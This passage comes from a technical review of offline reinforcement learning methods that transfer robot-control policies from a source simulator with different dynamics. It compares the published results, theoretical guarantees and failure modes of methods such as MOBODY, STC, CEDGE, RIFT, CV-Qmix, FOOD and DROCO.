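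The policy maximises Q and also imitates recorded actions. Its imitation loss is

exp( Q(s, π(s)) / mean|Q| ) × (π(s) − a)²

The weight is meant to favour recorded actions that have a high value in the target domain. As published, however, it depends on the value of the policy's own action π(s), not the recorded action a. The formula therefore strengthens imitation in valuable states, but gives good and bad actions recorded in the same state equal weight.

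Guo and colleagues tested MOBODY with three seeds on 32 gravity and friction settings, all with medium-quality data. MOBODY averaged 44.6 and pooled IQL averaged 28.2. MOBODY beat pooled IQL by 22.5 points when gravity or friction was multiplied by 0.1 or 5, and by 10.4 points when the multiplier was 0.5 or 2. On 32 kinematic and morphology settings, MOBODY averaged 47.3 and pooled IQL averaged 35.1.

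Both the model and the imitation weights improved MOBODY's performance. Training the model only on target data lowered the average across eight Walker2d settings from 50.8 to 34.0, and removing the imitation weights instead lowered it to 32.8. The gain in accuracy was smaller. MOBODY's rollouts had an average mean squared error of 1.63 across four settings, compared with 1.84 for a single model trained on pooled data.

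SRPO, which rewards the policy for visiting states typical of good behaviour, beat MOBODY by 39.6 points on HalfCheetah with half the friction and by 33.5 on Hopper with half the gravity, though Guo and colleagues describe MOBODY's losses to SRPO and other methods in a few settings as slight. SRPO scored 109.2 and 67.1 in their results, but *RIFT* reports 66.7 and 12.4 for it in the same two settings. Differences in implementation or tuning can evidently be larger than the differences between methods.

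### Repairing the action

STC, the method in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction*, keeps a source transition's state s and next state s′ but replaces its action. An *inverse model*, trained on target data, predicts which action would lead from s to s′ in the target domain. In the leg example, STC would replace the command 0.5 with 0.8. STC also adjusts the recorded reward, using the slope of a learned reward model to estimate how much the change of action affects it.

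Because there are so few target transitions, the inverse model is unreliable for unfamiliar movements. In preliminary experiments, repairing every source transition did not consistently help. STC therefore estimates how far the original and repaired transitions each are from the target dynamics, and accepts the repair only if it is clearly closer.

When STC rejects a repair, it keeps the original source transition in training because it may still contain useful shared behaviour. This check can exclude a bad repair, but it leaves misleading source data in place. In the earlier shortcut example, a careful operator never recorded the shortcut in the target domain, so the inverse model has no target data on it to learn from. STC would probably reject the repair, and the learner would still train on the original transition, in which the shortcut gives a reward of 10.

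STC's published averages are nevertheless good. In 20 gravity and morphology settings with medium-quality source data and varying target data, STC averaged 41.0, OTDF 36.2 and pooled IQL 28.1. In 12 settings with half the friction, STC averaged 56.3, OTDF 52.6 and pooled IQL 53.1. STC scored below pooled IQL in four of those 12 settings, by as much as 13.6 points on Ant with medium-expert target data.

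### Generating several steps at once

When a model predicts one time step at a time, an error in one prediction can carry into the next. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to MOBODY and proposes CEDGE, which generates several time steps together. CEDGE uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from data. It adds random noise to segments of source trajectories and trains the network to recover the originals. To generate a new segment, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise over 20 denoising steps.

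Left alone, the network would produce source-like trajectories. CEDGE therefore nudges the segment at every cleaning step in the direction that lowers an *energy*:

E(τ) = Σₜ [ log P_src(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − log P_tar(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) − γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + log π_src(aₜ | sₜ) ]

- The first two terms are DARC's correction with the sign reversed, estimated with the same pair of classifiers. They favour next states that are more likely in the target domain.
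- The reward term favours segments with high returns.
- The last term, in which π_src is the policy that produced the source data, offsets that policy's habits.

These terms follow from a goal much like DARC's. CEDGE is designed to generate trajectories with probability proportional to q_src(τ) exp(−E(τ)), where q_src is the distribution of source trajectories. If a trajectory has zero probability under q_src, its probability remains zero for any finite energy E(τ), so in the exact theory CEDGE has the same support problem as DARC. Any movement absent from the source distribution must come from the network's generalisation.

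The objection about accumulating errors is also weaker in these experiments because many of the generated sequences are short. MOBODY's rollouts last at most three steps. CEDGE's segments have only four steps for HalfCheetah and Ant, though they have 32 for Walker2d and Hopper.

CEDGE uses the classifiers to rank the finished segments by how well they match the target dynamics, keeps the best, and then selects from those by predicted return. It trains IQL on the remaining segments and the target data, without any recorded source transitions. Over the same 32 gravity and friction settings, CEDGE averaged 47.0, slightly above MOBODY's 44.6. Using the diffusion model directly to plan each action gave only 28.4. The diffusion model can be reused for new target domains, which cut the training time for one Walker2d task from about 9.1 hours to 4.8.

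Guo and colleagues did not compare MOBODY with a policy trained on target data alone. The CEDGE experiments include that comparison for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which make up 16 of the 32 settings. The table gives average normalised scores, with shifts grouped by the factor that multiplies gravity or friction.

| Training method | Eight severe shifts (0.1 or 5) | Eight milder shifts (0.5 or 2) |
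|---|---|---|
| Source-only IQL | 8.5 | 42.7 |
| Target-only IQL | 51.6 | 40.3 |
| Pooled IQL | 19.7 | 48.9 |
| MOBODY | 47.7 | 55.9 |
| CEDGE | 56.2 | 47.2 |

MOBODY's large advantage over pooled training under severe shifts therefore does not show that it used the source data well there. Pooling had lost most of the performance achievable with target data alone, and MOBODY recovered most but not all of that loss. It scored below target-only IQL in five of the 16 settings, by as much as 24.7 points on Walker2d with a tenth of the friction. The comparison is imperfect because MOBODY does not use IQL to train its policy.

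CEDGE lost to target-only IQL in one of the 16 settings, by 1.8 points. It does less well under milder shifts, where the recorded source transitions it discards are nearly correct. On HalfCheetah with half the gravity, it scored 2.5, while pooled IQL scored 44.2 and source-only IQL scored 45.0. The target dataset is almost useless for training in that setting, since IQL scored 1.5 with target data alone. It is unclear what the generated segments lacked, because planning with the same diffusion model scored 49.8.

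These results also affect how to interpret an experiment in which Guo and colleagues reduced MOBODY's target data. Its average across four HalfCheetah shifts fell only from 52.1 with 5,000 target transitions to 44.1 with 500, which they took as evidence that the method works with little target data. However, all four shifts were mild, and source-only IQL averages 51.2 on them, so a method could do well in this test without learning much about the target domain.

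### Relabelling returns

REAG changes the returns attached to source trajectories rather than generating new transitions. The relabeled trajectories are used to train a *decision transformer*, a sequence model that learns to predict each recorded action from the history of states and actions and the return that followed. In use, an engineer specifies a high return, and the model predicts the actions that usually precede one. The model does not bootstrap, so errors from a wrong next state cannot spread through Bellman targets. But a source trajectory's original return may be unattainable or unremarkable in the target domain.

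Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Return Augmented Decision Transformer for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, propose two corrections. One adds DARA's reward corrections over the rest of the trajectory to the return. The other rescales each source return g to match the mean μ and standard deviation σ of target returns:

g_new = μ_tar + σ_tar (g − μ_src) / σ_src

If source returns have a mean of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 500, and target returns have a mean of 1,500 and a standard deviation of 200, a source return of 4,000 becomes 1,900. The method estimates these means and standard deviations separately for each state and action.

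The justification comes from Bayes' rule. With unlimited data, the model's probability of choosing action a when asked for return R is proportional to

π_data(a | s) × P(return = R | s, a)

where π_data is the policy that collected the data. If the same policy collected both datasets, the first factor is the same in both domains, and rescaling makes the second factor match as well, provided the returns are normally distributed. The assumption about π_data matters in practice. Suppose an expert collected the source data and a mediocre policy the target data. Matching the averages would label the expert's typical performance as mediocre, and a request for a high return would no longer point to it.

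Wang and colleagues report that both corrections improved three kinds of decision transformer, and that rescaling helped more. In MOBODY's tests, where both datasets were of medium quality, REAG with rescaling averaged 30.8 on the gravity and friction settings, second to MOBODY. It averaged 28.7 on the kinematic and morphology settings, below pooled IQL's 35.1, and 43.5 on eight hand-manipulation settings, above MOBODY's 41.6.

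### Transferring the change from low to high reward

RIFT also avoids assuming that source transitions are correct. It asks how high-reward transitions differ from low-reward ones in the source data, and applies the same change to target transitions. Two steps may cover the same distance, for example, while one uses much less motor effort. The way to save effort may be similar under a different gravity, even if the exact movements are not. The algorithm has five steps:

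1. It labels the 20% of transitions with the lowest rewards in each domain as low and the 20% with the highest as high.
2. It trains a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses each transition (s, a, s′) into 16 numbers and can decode them again. Both domains share the network. An extra loss pushes low-reward transitions towards −1.4 on the first of these numbers and high-reward ones towards +1.4, so that "better" points in the same direction in both domains.
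3. It rescales the source points to the target data's means and standard deviations, and pairs low-reward with high-reward source points by optimal transport.
4. It fits an affine function, δ(u) = Wu + b, to the differences within the pairs. Here u contains the 16 numbers and the reward.
5. It adds δ(u) to each low-reward target transition, decodes the result into a new transition and uses the new reward as its label.

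Suppose each transition is a single number, the low-reward source points are 0 and 1, and the high-reward source points are 3 and 5. Optimal transport pairs 0 with 3 and 1 with 5. The differences are 3 and 4, which gives δ(u) = 3 + u. A low-reward target transition at 0.5 then moves by 3.5, to 4. Such a simple function cannot describe complicated differences, but it has few parameters, and nearly all the data for fitting them come from the source.

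*RIFT* bounds the distance between generated transitions and real high-reward target transitions:

distance ≤ L(ε_est + ε_tr) + ε_dec

The term ε_est is the error in estimating the change from a limited number of source samples, ε_tr measures how much that change differs between domains, and ε_dec is the decoder's error. L bounds how much the decoder can magnify errors. More source data reduces only part of ε_est, so it cannot correct for a change that differs between domains.

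Whether the change learned from the source data suits the target data depends on how the two differ once encoded. A constant change (W = 0) still fits exactly if all the points have moved by the same amount, but not if they have rotated. After a half-turn, the change would lead away from high-reward behaviour, but RIFT would still add the reward increase it learned from the source, so the generated transition would pair poor behaviour with a high-reward label. The loss in step 2 discourages this mismatch but can't rule it out, and according to the paper, RIFT has no way to detect failure under larger dynamics shifts.

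RIFT had the highest mean in 16 of 24 settings in its main comparison. Another experiment varied the amount of target data in eight gravity and morphology settings. RIFT and the IQL baseline could each train with or without recorded source transitions, whichever scored better on the task. These are average normalised scores:

| Target transitions | IQL | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32.2 | 30.7 |
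| 1,000 | 36.1 | 36.7 |
| 2,500 | 42.1 | 49.8 |
| 5,000 | 44.9 | 56.4 |

RIFT thus helps least when target data are scarcest. With 500 target transitions, it has only 100 low-reward ones to start from, and the autoencoder has little target data to learn from. The experiment did not establish which of these caused the performance loss.

Another test measured how much the source-derived change contributes by learning the change from target transitions instead. With 5,000 target transitions, this version averaged 53.0 and kept 8.0 points of RIFT's 11.5-point gain over IQL, although its autoencoder still used source data. Training the policy directly on recorded source transitions was often harmful. RIFT averaged 49.0 when it never used them for policy training and 35.1 when they made up half of every batch.

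All these tests used tasks that reward the robot at every step. Immediate reward can be a poor guide, because a robot may earn a high reward for lunging just before it falls. Classifying transitions by their rewards over the next 5, 10 or 20 steps did not consistently improve results, but the tasks had few delayed rewards that could have made a difference.

### When the shared part is wrong

Each method treats some part of the source data as valid in the target domain. If that part is not valid there, the method can produce incorrect training data that look normal.

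| Method | What it assumes carries over | Possible result if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| MOBODY | How the body moves, once each domain's commands are translated | A smooth rollout that follows the source's physics |
| STC | Next states that some target action can also reach | An action label for a movement the target robot cannot make |
| CEDGE | The form of movements lasting several steps | A well-formed trajectory that is impossible in the target domain |
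| REAG | The policy that collected the data, and how returns rank | A return label that promises too much or too little |
| RIFT | The direction from low to high reward | A high-reward label on poor behaviour |

Guo and colleagues argue that if the source and target domains shared too little structure for MOBODY to work, the assumptions behind competing methods would fail too. That may be true of other methods that use source data, but training only on target data does not assume that the domains share structure.

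The methods' built-in checks can miss errors because they are not independent of the process that generates the data. MOBODY lowers the reward when its seven models' predictions differ, but all seven have the same structure and are trained on the same data. An error in what they share can lead them all to predict the same wrong next state, which keeps the penalty small. STC checks its repairs using what it learned from the same few target transitions that trained its inverse model. CEDGE selects segments with the same classifiers that guided their generation, so a segment that scores well because of a classifier's error is likely to pass.

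RIFT checked its generated data by placing the simulated target robot in each generated state, taking the generated action and comparing the outcome with the generated next state. On HalfCheetah, the error was about a tenth of a typical one-step movement. On Walker2d with half the gravity, it was about seven typical one-step movements, although the reward labels were nearly correct. Encoding and decoding real transitions there caused an error of only 0.65 typical movements, so most of the error came from the added change.

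Even so, RIFT raised the score in that setting from 30.6 to 46.5. Across the eight settings, the accuracy of the next states did not predict the gain, so a good score is not evidence that the generated transitions are correct. An engineer with only stored data could not check the transitions this way, because the check requires the target environment.

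## How can a learner limit its reliance on source data?

Corrected, selected and generated transitions can all contain errors that are undetectable from the training data. A method can instead assume that some source data will be wrong and limit how much the source data can change the learner's estimates or policy.

### A fixed source weight

The simplest limit is a fixed source weight w. The learner minimises

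(1 − w) E_tar[(Q − y)²] + w E_src[(Q − y)²]

where y is the Bellman target. In *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples*, which appeared in its final form in February 2026, Chen and colleagues worked out how w should depend on the amount of target data and the dynamics gap. If the two datasets contain the recorded states and actions in about the same proportions, their bound on the expected extra error in one round of learning is roughly

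(1 − w)² ς + w² ξ + e^(−NC) ξ

- ς measures noise. It is the variance of the Bellman target divided by the number of target recordings, for the state and action where this figure is largest.
- ξ measures bias. It is the squared difference between the two domains' average Bellman targets, for the state and action where they differ most.
- N is the number of target transitions, and C is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the target domain.

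The best weight is w* = ς/(ς + ξ). In the earlier example with four target recordings, noise and bias were both 100, so w* = 0.5. With 100 recordings, the noise falls to 4 and w* falls to 0.04. Even the best weight then lowers the expected error only from 4 to 3.85.

The term e^(−NC) ξ does not depend on w. It covers states and actions missing from the target data, so the learner can judge them only from source data.

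This bound averages over the next states that the target dataset might have recorded. A worst-case version holds with probability at least 1 − δ and adds a term for unlucky samples. The term shrinks as 1/√N, but it grows with the number of states times the number of actions, and with up to the square of the effective horizon. It disappears at w = 1 because the analysis treats the source dataset as large enough to have no noise. "Worst case" therefore refers to bad luck in the target data, not an unusually harmful shift, and guarding against it can mean relying more on source data. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 5,000 target transitions, the term includes a factor of 10,000/√5,000 ≈ 141, before accounting for the horizon. Chen and colleagues describe this bound as mainly of conceptual interest.

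Their experiments tried seven weights from 0 to 1. With 1,000 target transitions and the most distant source levels, the best weight was 0, 0.5 or 1 in only two of ten combinations of Procgen game and algorithm. These are the best weights for IQL in three games:

| Game | Large gap, 1,000 target transitions | Medium gap, 1,000 | Small gap, 1,000 | Small gap, 2,500 | Small gap, 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
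| Maze | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Miner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Climber | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best weight on source data rises as the gap between source and target dynamics narrows, and falls as target data accumulate, as the theory predicts. Two MuJoCo tasks with scaled gravity and friction showed the same pattern. But the experimenters found these weights by testing the resulting policies, which an offline user cannot do. Chen and colleagues also say that the theoretically optimal weight is unlikely to be computable in practice.

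### Using a simulator to cancel noise

Statisticians have a way to use a biased source without inheriting its bias, called a *control variate*. Suppose an engineer wants a robot's average value over all the situations it meets in the target domain. The true average is 21, but the engineer has recordings from only four situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Situation 4 | Average |
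|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target recording | 12 | 30 | 18 | 40 | 25 |
| Simulator, same situation | 20 | 42 | 24 | 54 | 35 |

The simulator is easy to run, so the engineer also runs it over the full range of situations and gets an average of 30. Its average for the four recorded situations is 35, which suggests that they were unusually favourable. Subtracting the 5-point difference from the target average gives 25 − (35 − 30) = 20. An equal mixture of the target average and the simulator's overall average would give 27.5. The simulator is 9 points too high overall, but this error affects both 35 and 30, so the subtraction removes it.

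In general, the estimate is X − λ(Y − E[Y]), where X is the target result, Y is the simulator's result for the same situations, and λ sets the strength of the correction. For any fixed λ, the expected value is still that of X. The variance is

σ_X² + λ²σ_Y² − 2λ Cov(X, Y)

which is lowest at λ = Cov(X, Y)/σ_Y². At that value, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the original variance, and a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91%. Too strong a correction does harm. If X and Y have equal variances and a correlation of 0.3, λ = 1 raises the variance by 40%.

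### CV-Qmix

Hemo and colleagues build this correction into Q-learning, in a method called CV-Qmix. For each recorded target step, they reset the simulator to the same state, take the same action and record the simulated next state. This gives two Bellman errors for the same state and action:

δ_tar = Q(s, a) − (r + γV(s′_tar))

δ_src = Q(s, a) − (r + γE_src[V(s′)])

CV-Qmix minimises

E_tar[δ_tar² − λδ_src²] + λE_src[κ(s, a) δ_src²]

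κ(s, a) is the *density ratio*, which is how often a state-action pair occurs in the target domain divided by how often it occurs in the source domain. Like the importance weights in H2O, κ turns an average over source data into one over target data, here for state-action pairs. The two simulator terms therefore cancel in expectation, leaving E_tar[δ_tar²], the loss of target-only training. So the gradient is unbiased however wrong the simulator is, provided that κ is correct and the source data cover the target's states and actions. In a finite dataset, the terms do not cancel exactly, and what remains offsets part of the noise, as the 5 points did in the example.

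Because κ ignores next states, it avoids the difficulty that DARC's ratio has with deterministic dynamics.

The simulator's errors reappear in the variance of the gradient:

(1/n) [ Var(b_tar − λb_src) + σ_tar² + λ²σ_src²/K ] + (λ²/N) σ_κ²

- n and N are the numbers of target and source steps, and K is the number of simulated next states per target step.
- b_tar and b_src are the average gradients at a given state and action in the two domains.
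- σ_tar² and σ_src² measure the noise from random next states.
- σ_κ² is the noise that weighting by κ introduces.

With enough simulation, the terms containing K and N vanish. The mismatch between the domains enters through

Var(b_tar − λb_src) ≤ 2(1 − λ)² Var(b_tar) + 8λ²γ²G²Δ²

where Δ² is the average squared difference between the expected next-state values in the two domains, and G limits the size of Q's gradient. A poor simulator therefore makes the gradient noisier, but the extra noise shrinks as n grows. In pooled training, the same mismatch shifts the estimate itself, and collecting more target data at the same source weight does not remove the shift. Setting λ = 0 gives target-only training, so the best λ can never give a higher variance than target-only training has.

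The practical algorithm meets these conditions only approximately. A classifier estimates κ, and any error in the estimate restores some bias. If the estimate is 20% too high everywhere, the simulator terms leave a bias of 0.2λ times the average source gradient. CV-Qmix also drops both simulator terms wherever the estimated κ exceeds 3, because large ratios are noisy. This masking adds no bias, since it depends only on the state and action. The algorithm does depart from the theory by calculating λ from losses instead of gradients and by replacing a negative total loss with zero.

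The resets are a stricter requirement. Resetting MuJoCo to a recorded state is easy, but a robot that sees its surroundings only through a camera may not know its full state. The simulator also has to replay the target steps, so two stored logs are not enough. In the offline version, Hemo and colleagues also assume they know the policy that collected the target data, so that they can use it to collect source data with similar states and actions.

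### How CV-Qmix performed

The humanoid experiment compared each method's estimated Q-values with the average return of ten real rollouts from the same state and action. Gravity in the two domains differed by about 21 degrees in direction and 13% in strength. CV-Qmix had a lower error than target-only estimation at every data budget. But plain mixing had the lowest error at the smallest budget, and CV-Qmix overtook it only after about 2,000 target samples. The best fixed λ was 0.8, and the automatic choice came close to it.

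Another experiment trained policies in the simulator and then fine-tuned them in the target domain, with three sizes of dynamics gap and five seeds. For Ant, the large gap combined gravity tilted by 30 degrees, 2.5 times the floor friction, weaker ankle motors and a displaced centre of mass. For Walker2d, it combined an 8-degree tilt with 2.5 times the foot friction. The comparison included PAR, which lowers rewards according to mismatch, and VGDF, which filters transitions by value.

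| Gap | Ant | Walker2d | Average λ, Ant | Average λ, Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | CV-Qmix similar to the others | All methods similar | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Medium | CV-Qmix similar to the others | All methods similar | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Large | CV-Qmix clearly best | CV-Qmix and VGDF best; plain mixing and PAR degrade | 0.08 | 0.25 |

PAR's results stayed close to those of plain mixing. Hemo and colleagues attribute this to the source next states, which PAR leaves in its Bellman targets. The penalty coefficient of 1 may also have been too small.

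CV-Qmix reduced its use of the simulator as the gap grew, without being given the size of the gap. But this makes its clear win on Ant harder to explain. If the source and target losses vary about equally, λ = 0.08 implies a correlation of 0.08, which would remove less than 1% of the variance. The advantage over target-only training may instead come from CV-Qmix's higher update rate (five updates per target step rather than one, according to the published settings) or from training its policy partly on simulated states. The comparison with plain mixing, PAR and VGDF is fairer because they had the same update rate as CV-Qmix.

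In the offline experiments, CQL was trained on 2,000 target and 100,000 source transitions for Hopper, a hopping robot, and ten times as many of each for a puck-sliding arm. In box plots over ten seeds, CV-Qmix scored higher than both plain mixing and target-only training on both tasks, and its results on Hopper were also less spread out. Hemo and colleagues conclude that CV-Qmix depends less on when training stops. The plots are weak evidence for this because they average performance over the last 50,000 of 200,000 updates, which can hide a checkpoint at which the policy has temporarily collapsed.

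### Staying close to observed target behaviour

A learner can also limit its policy instead of its value estimates. Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023), in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, propose FOOD, a method for engineers who have a running simulator and only a few target trajectories. FOOD trains a policy in the source domain, runs it about five times in the target domain, and then continues training in the source domain with the objective

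(source advantage) − α × D(ν_src, ν_tar)

ν_src describes how often each transition occurs when the policy runs in the source domain, ν_tar describes the recorded target transitions, and D measures the difference between the two. In practice, a discriminator supplies an imitation reward, as in DARAIL. The reward here is for transitions that look like the target recordings. The policy trains only in the source domain, so target data affect it only through this reward.

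The method follows from a bound on the return:

J_tar ≥ J_src − (2R_max/(1 − γ)) × TV(ν_src, ν_tar)

TV is the total variation distance between the transitions that the same policy produces in the two domains. If this distance is small, a policy that does well in the source domain must also do well in the target domain. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.01 allows the policy's return to fall by up to 2 points in the target domain, and a distance of 0.5 allows it to fall by up to 100, the highest possible return.

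Daoudi and colleagues tested three versions of FOOD, which compare states, state-action pairs or whole transitions, in eight environments. The table shows average returns in four of those environments. Target-only training used CQL on the same few trajectories. The action-noise method trained in the simulator with random disturbances and no target data.

| Environment | Source-only | Target-only | DARC | Action noise | FOOD (states) | FOOD (transitions) |
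|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, changed gravity | −1,964 | −1,683 | −3,511 | −2,312 | −485 | −2,327 |
| Cheetah, broken joint | 1,793 | 143 | 2,501 | 3,341 | 3,888 | 3,921 |
| Cheetah, changed friction | 1,427 | −466 | 3,302 | 6,277 | 3,212 | 3,289 |
| Minitaur, simplified motors | 8.9 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 | 15.7 | 17.6 |

The version that compares transitions beat both source-only and target-only training in seven of the eight environments. On the pendulum, it and the version that compares state-action pairs both did worse than either kind of training. The state-action version returned −2,224. The bound supports the transition version, so the theory did not predict which version would fail. On two Cheetah tasks, including the one with changed friction, simply adding noise to the actions beat all three versions.

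If α is too low, the policy can exploit the simulator, and if it is too high, the policy only copies the recorded behaviour, which itself came from a source-trained policy. In the Minitaur environment, α = 5 did worse than source-only training. Daoudi and colleagues chose α for each environment by grid search and discarded some target trajectories in which the policy performed poorly. They recommend a value near 1 when the underlying algorithm normalizes its advantages.

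### Planning for bad next states

A robot can change after training, for example as its joints wear. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how well policies trained with source data tolerate such changes. They trained IGDF, which selects source transitions by similarity, on Hopper and then restricted the target robot's joints. With the full expert target dataset, its score fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and by 72.4% under a hard one. With a tenth of the target data, the losses were larger at every level. An easy change in body shape then lowered the score by 66.9%, compared with 21.8% when the full dataset was used. The experiment included no learner trained on target data alone, so it does not show whether source data contributed to this fragility.

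DROCO, their proposed method, makes the learner pessimistic about source transitions. Seven networks learn the target dynamics, and each predicts the next state for a source state and action. DROCO then uses the Bellman target

y = r + γ[V(s′) − βu], where u = V(s′) − minᵢ V(ŝ′ᵢ)

Suppose the reward is 1, the recorded next state is worth 50 and the lowest-valued prediction is worth 9. Then u = 50 − 9 = 41. With β = 1, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 9 = 9.9, so the value of the recorded next state has no effect on it. With β = 0.1, the target is 46.4. DROCO also uses the *Huber loss* for source data, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so a single extreme error has a limited effect. Target transitions keep their ordinary Bellman targets and squared errors.

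The main tests used four robots, four grades of data and a tenth of the usual target data. These are average normalised scores over 16 settings for each kind of shift, calculated from the published totals:

| Shift | Pooled IQL | IGDF | OTDF | DROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | 57.8 | 60.3 | 60.6 | 69.1 |
| Morphology | 61.4 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

DROCO scored below pooled IQL in three of the 32 settings. The gap was 2 points or less in two of them and 16.9 points in the third, Walker2d with restricted joints and medium-expert data. The results do not include a learner trained only on target data, so they cannot show whether the source data lowered any scores.

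DROCO also tolerated later changes better than IGDF and OTDF. On HalfCheetah with expert data, a mild joint restriction lowered DROCO's score by 19.3%, from 67.4 to 54.4, and more than halved the scores of the other two. Under the strongest adversarial disturbance, which moves the robot to a nearby state with a low estimated value, DROCO lost 37.9%, OTDF 73.6% and IGDF 84.0%. Before any change, however, OTDF scored 79.6, higher than DROCO, so the better choice depends on how much the target robot will change.

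A larger β gives more protection and usually a lower score in the unchanged target domain. In tests on eight datasets, fixing β at 1 generally lowered performance but made the policy slightly more robust. For their main results, Qiao and colleagues chose β separately for each dataset and used 0.1 in 16 of the 32 settings. In those 16 settings, the learner kept nine tenths of the difference between the recorded value and the pessimistic value.

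### Starting from an estimate of the target

Robust reinforcement learning generally chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over an *uncertainty set*, a collection of possible dynamics. If this set is centred on the source dynamics, it must be wide enough to reach the target. Suppose a robot slips on 40% of steps in the source domain and 10% in the target domain. A set that extends equally in both directions must include 70% to reach 10%, so the learner plans for a robot that slips on 70% of steps.

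*Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (Awad, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) instead centres the set on an estimate of the target dynamics. The estimate is the dynamics that make the target recordings most likely, within limits on how much the domains can differ. An engineer might derive such a limit from measurements of friction or motor strength. If five target steps contain no slips, the unconstrained estimate of the slip rate is 0%. If the engineer knows that the source and target slip rates differ by at most 35 percentage points, the estimate becomes 5%. A set from 0% to 10% then includes the true rate and is far less pessimistic.

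The limit has to be correct. If the engineer wrongly believes that the rates differ by at most 20 points, the estimate can never fall below 20%, no matter how much target data the learner collects.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the learned policy's worst-case return is at most 4d/(1 − γ)² below the best possible worst-case return, where d is the largest error in the estimated next-state probabilities. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, this bound is 4 points out of a possible 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same d, it is 400 points, which is uninformative because the maximum return is 100. If the engineer knows that most parameters are the same in both domains, the learner has fewer to estimate. A bound for this case is proportional to √(d₀/n), where d₀ is the number of parameters that differ and n is the number of target samples per state-action pair.

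In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, adding side information worked better than estimating from target samples alone, and a widened set centred on the source performed poorly. However, the experimenters used the true source and target dynamics to set the limits that served as side information. The most successful version capped the ratio of target to source probability for each next state at its true value plus one. The results therefore show how much nearly perfect side information helps, but an engineer with a real robot would not have such information.

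### What caution costs when the source is accurate

With a perfect simulator, source-only training could remove practically all noise by averaging over unlimited simulated next states. CV-Qmix cannot, because its gradient keeps the variance from random next states in the target data whatever the value of λ. This variance is σ_tar²/n for n target steps, so it is 25 if σ_tar² = 100 and n = 4. In a deterministic environment, it is zero.

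CV-Qmix also gives up the source data's wider coverage. An action that never occurs in the target domain has κ = 0, so source recordings of that action have no weight. This protects the learner from a false shortcut but also prevents it from learning a useful recovery move that appears only in the source data.

DROCO's caution lowers its value estimates. Suppose the values of its seven predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the seven is then about 6.8 points too low on average, even if the recorded next state was exactly right. With β = 1, this reduces the Bellman target by 6.7 points, and bootstrapping passes the error on to earlier states. With β = 0.1, the reduction is only 0.7 points. This is consistent with Qiao and colleagues' finding that values of β up to 1 suit most tasks because underestimation is the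 more common problem.

Limiting reliance on source data can reduce performance only slightly. CV-Qmix matched the other methods when the gap between source and target was small, even though its average λ was below one half. The loss is clearer when target data are scarcest, as with the smallest humanoid data budget. It is also clearer in Climber with the closest source levels, where IQL did best with a source weight of 1.

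### Does any method guarantee a result no worse than target-only training?

None of these methods guarantees that its final policy will earn at least as much as one trained on target data alone. Their guarantees concern other quantities:

| Method | What the theory guarantees | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed source weight | An upper limit on the Bellman error, lowest at w* | How to find w*, and the policy's return |
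| CV-Qmix | A gradient no noisier than in target-only training, with the true κ and the best λ | The effect of estimated ratios, and the policy's return |
| FOOD | A minimum target return, given the source return and the difference between trajectories | Whether this minimum exceeds the target-only return |
| DROCO | A minimum return under limited changes, if the uncertainty set covers the target's next states | Whether seven learned models cover them |
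| Robust transfer | A worst-case return close to the best possible, if the estimate is accurate | What happens when the side information is wrong |

CV-Qmix comes closest because its theory directly compares the method with target-only training. But a less noisy gradient does not ensure a better policy, because a small remaining error can still change which action looks best.

In the most relevant experiment, Hemo and colleagues gradually worsened the simulators for Ant and Walker2d by changing joint damping, friction and inertia, and limited the learners to one policy update per target step. With the most accurate simulators, plain mixing and CV-Qmix both outperformed target-only training. As the mismatch grew, plain mixing fell below target-only training, while CV-Qmix remained comparable to it. These results come from two robots and five seeds.

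## What do published results show below the average?

A literature search found no study that directly measures failure tails across off-dynamics methods. The closest is the offline experiment by Hemo and colleagues described earlier, whose box plots show the spread over ten training seeds. Most papers publish tables of means and standard deviations over five seeds. These tables don't show the worst episodes and give only a rough idea of the worst seeds, but readers can use them to compare results setting by setting and to calculate loss rates, worst losses and CVaR across settings.

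Model-based reinforcement learning, a neighbouring field, has the same problem. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) examines model-based policy optimisation, an algorithm that trains a policy on transitions from a learned model. The algorithm can succeed on one task and fail on a similar-looking one, depending on the dynamics, the reward scale and how the model was trained. The paper argues that average gains have little value if nobody can explain or predict failures on particular tasks.

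### Results from the ODRL benchmark

In the online–online case, Lyu and colleagues compared methods on 16 locomotion tasks with Ant and Walker2d, four mazes and four hand-manipulation tasks. No method was best on all of them. PAR, which lowers rewards according to representation mismatch, had the best results on locomotion but failed on the mazes and the hand tasks. Its locomotion average would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a method for a robotic hand. VGDF was about as good as PAR on locomotion and also did poorly on the hand tasks. Only DARC and an importance-weighted version of SAC did comparatively well on the hand tasks, although DARC struggled on Ant with shortened legs.

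Lyu and colleagues found that PAR often severely overestimated values on the hand tasks, which they attribute to poor reward penalties. Every method failed on the mazes. A likely reason is that the reward comes only at the goal, so an online learner must first reach it by chance. In the comparison described earlier, pooled IQL learned from stored data and reached the goal in most attempts.

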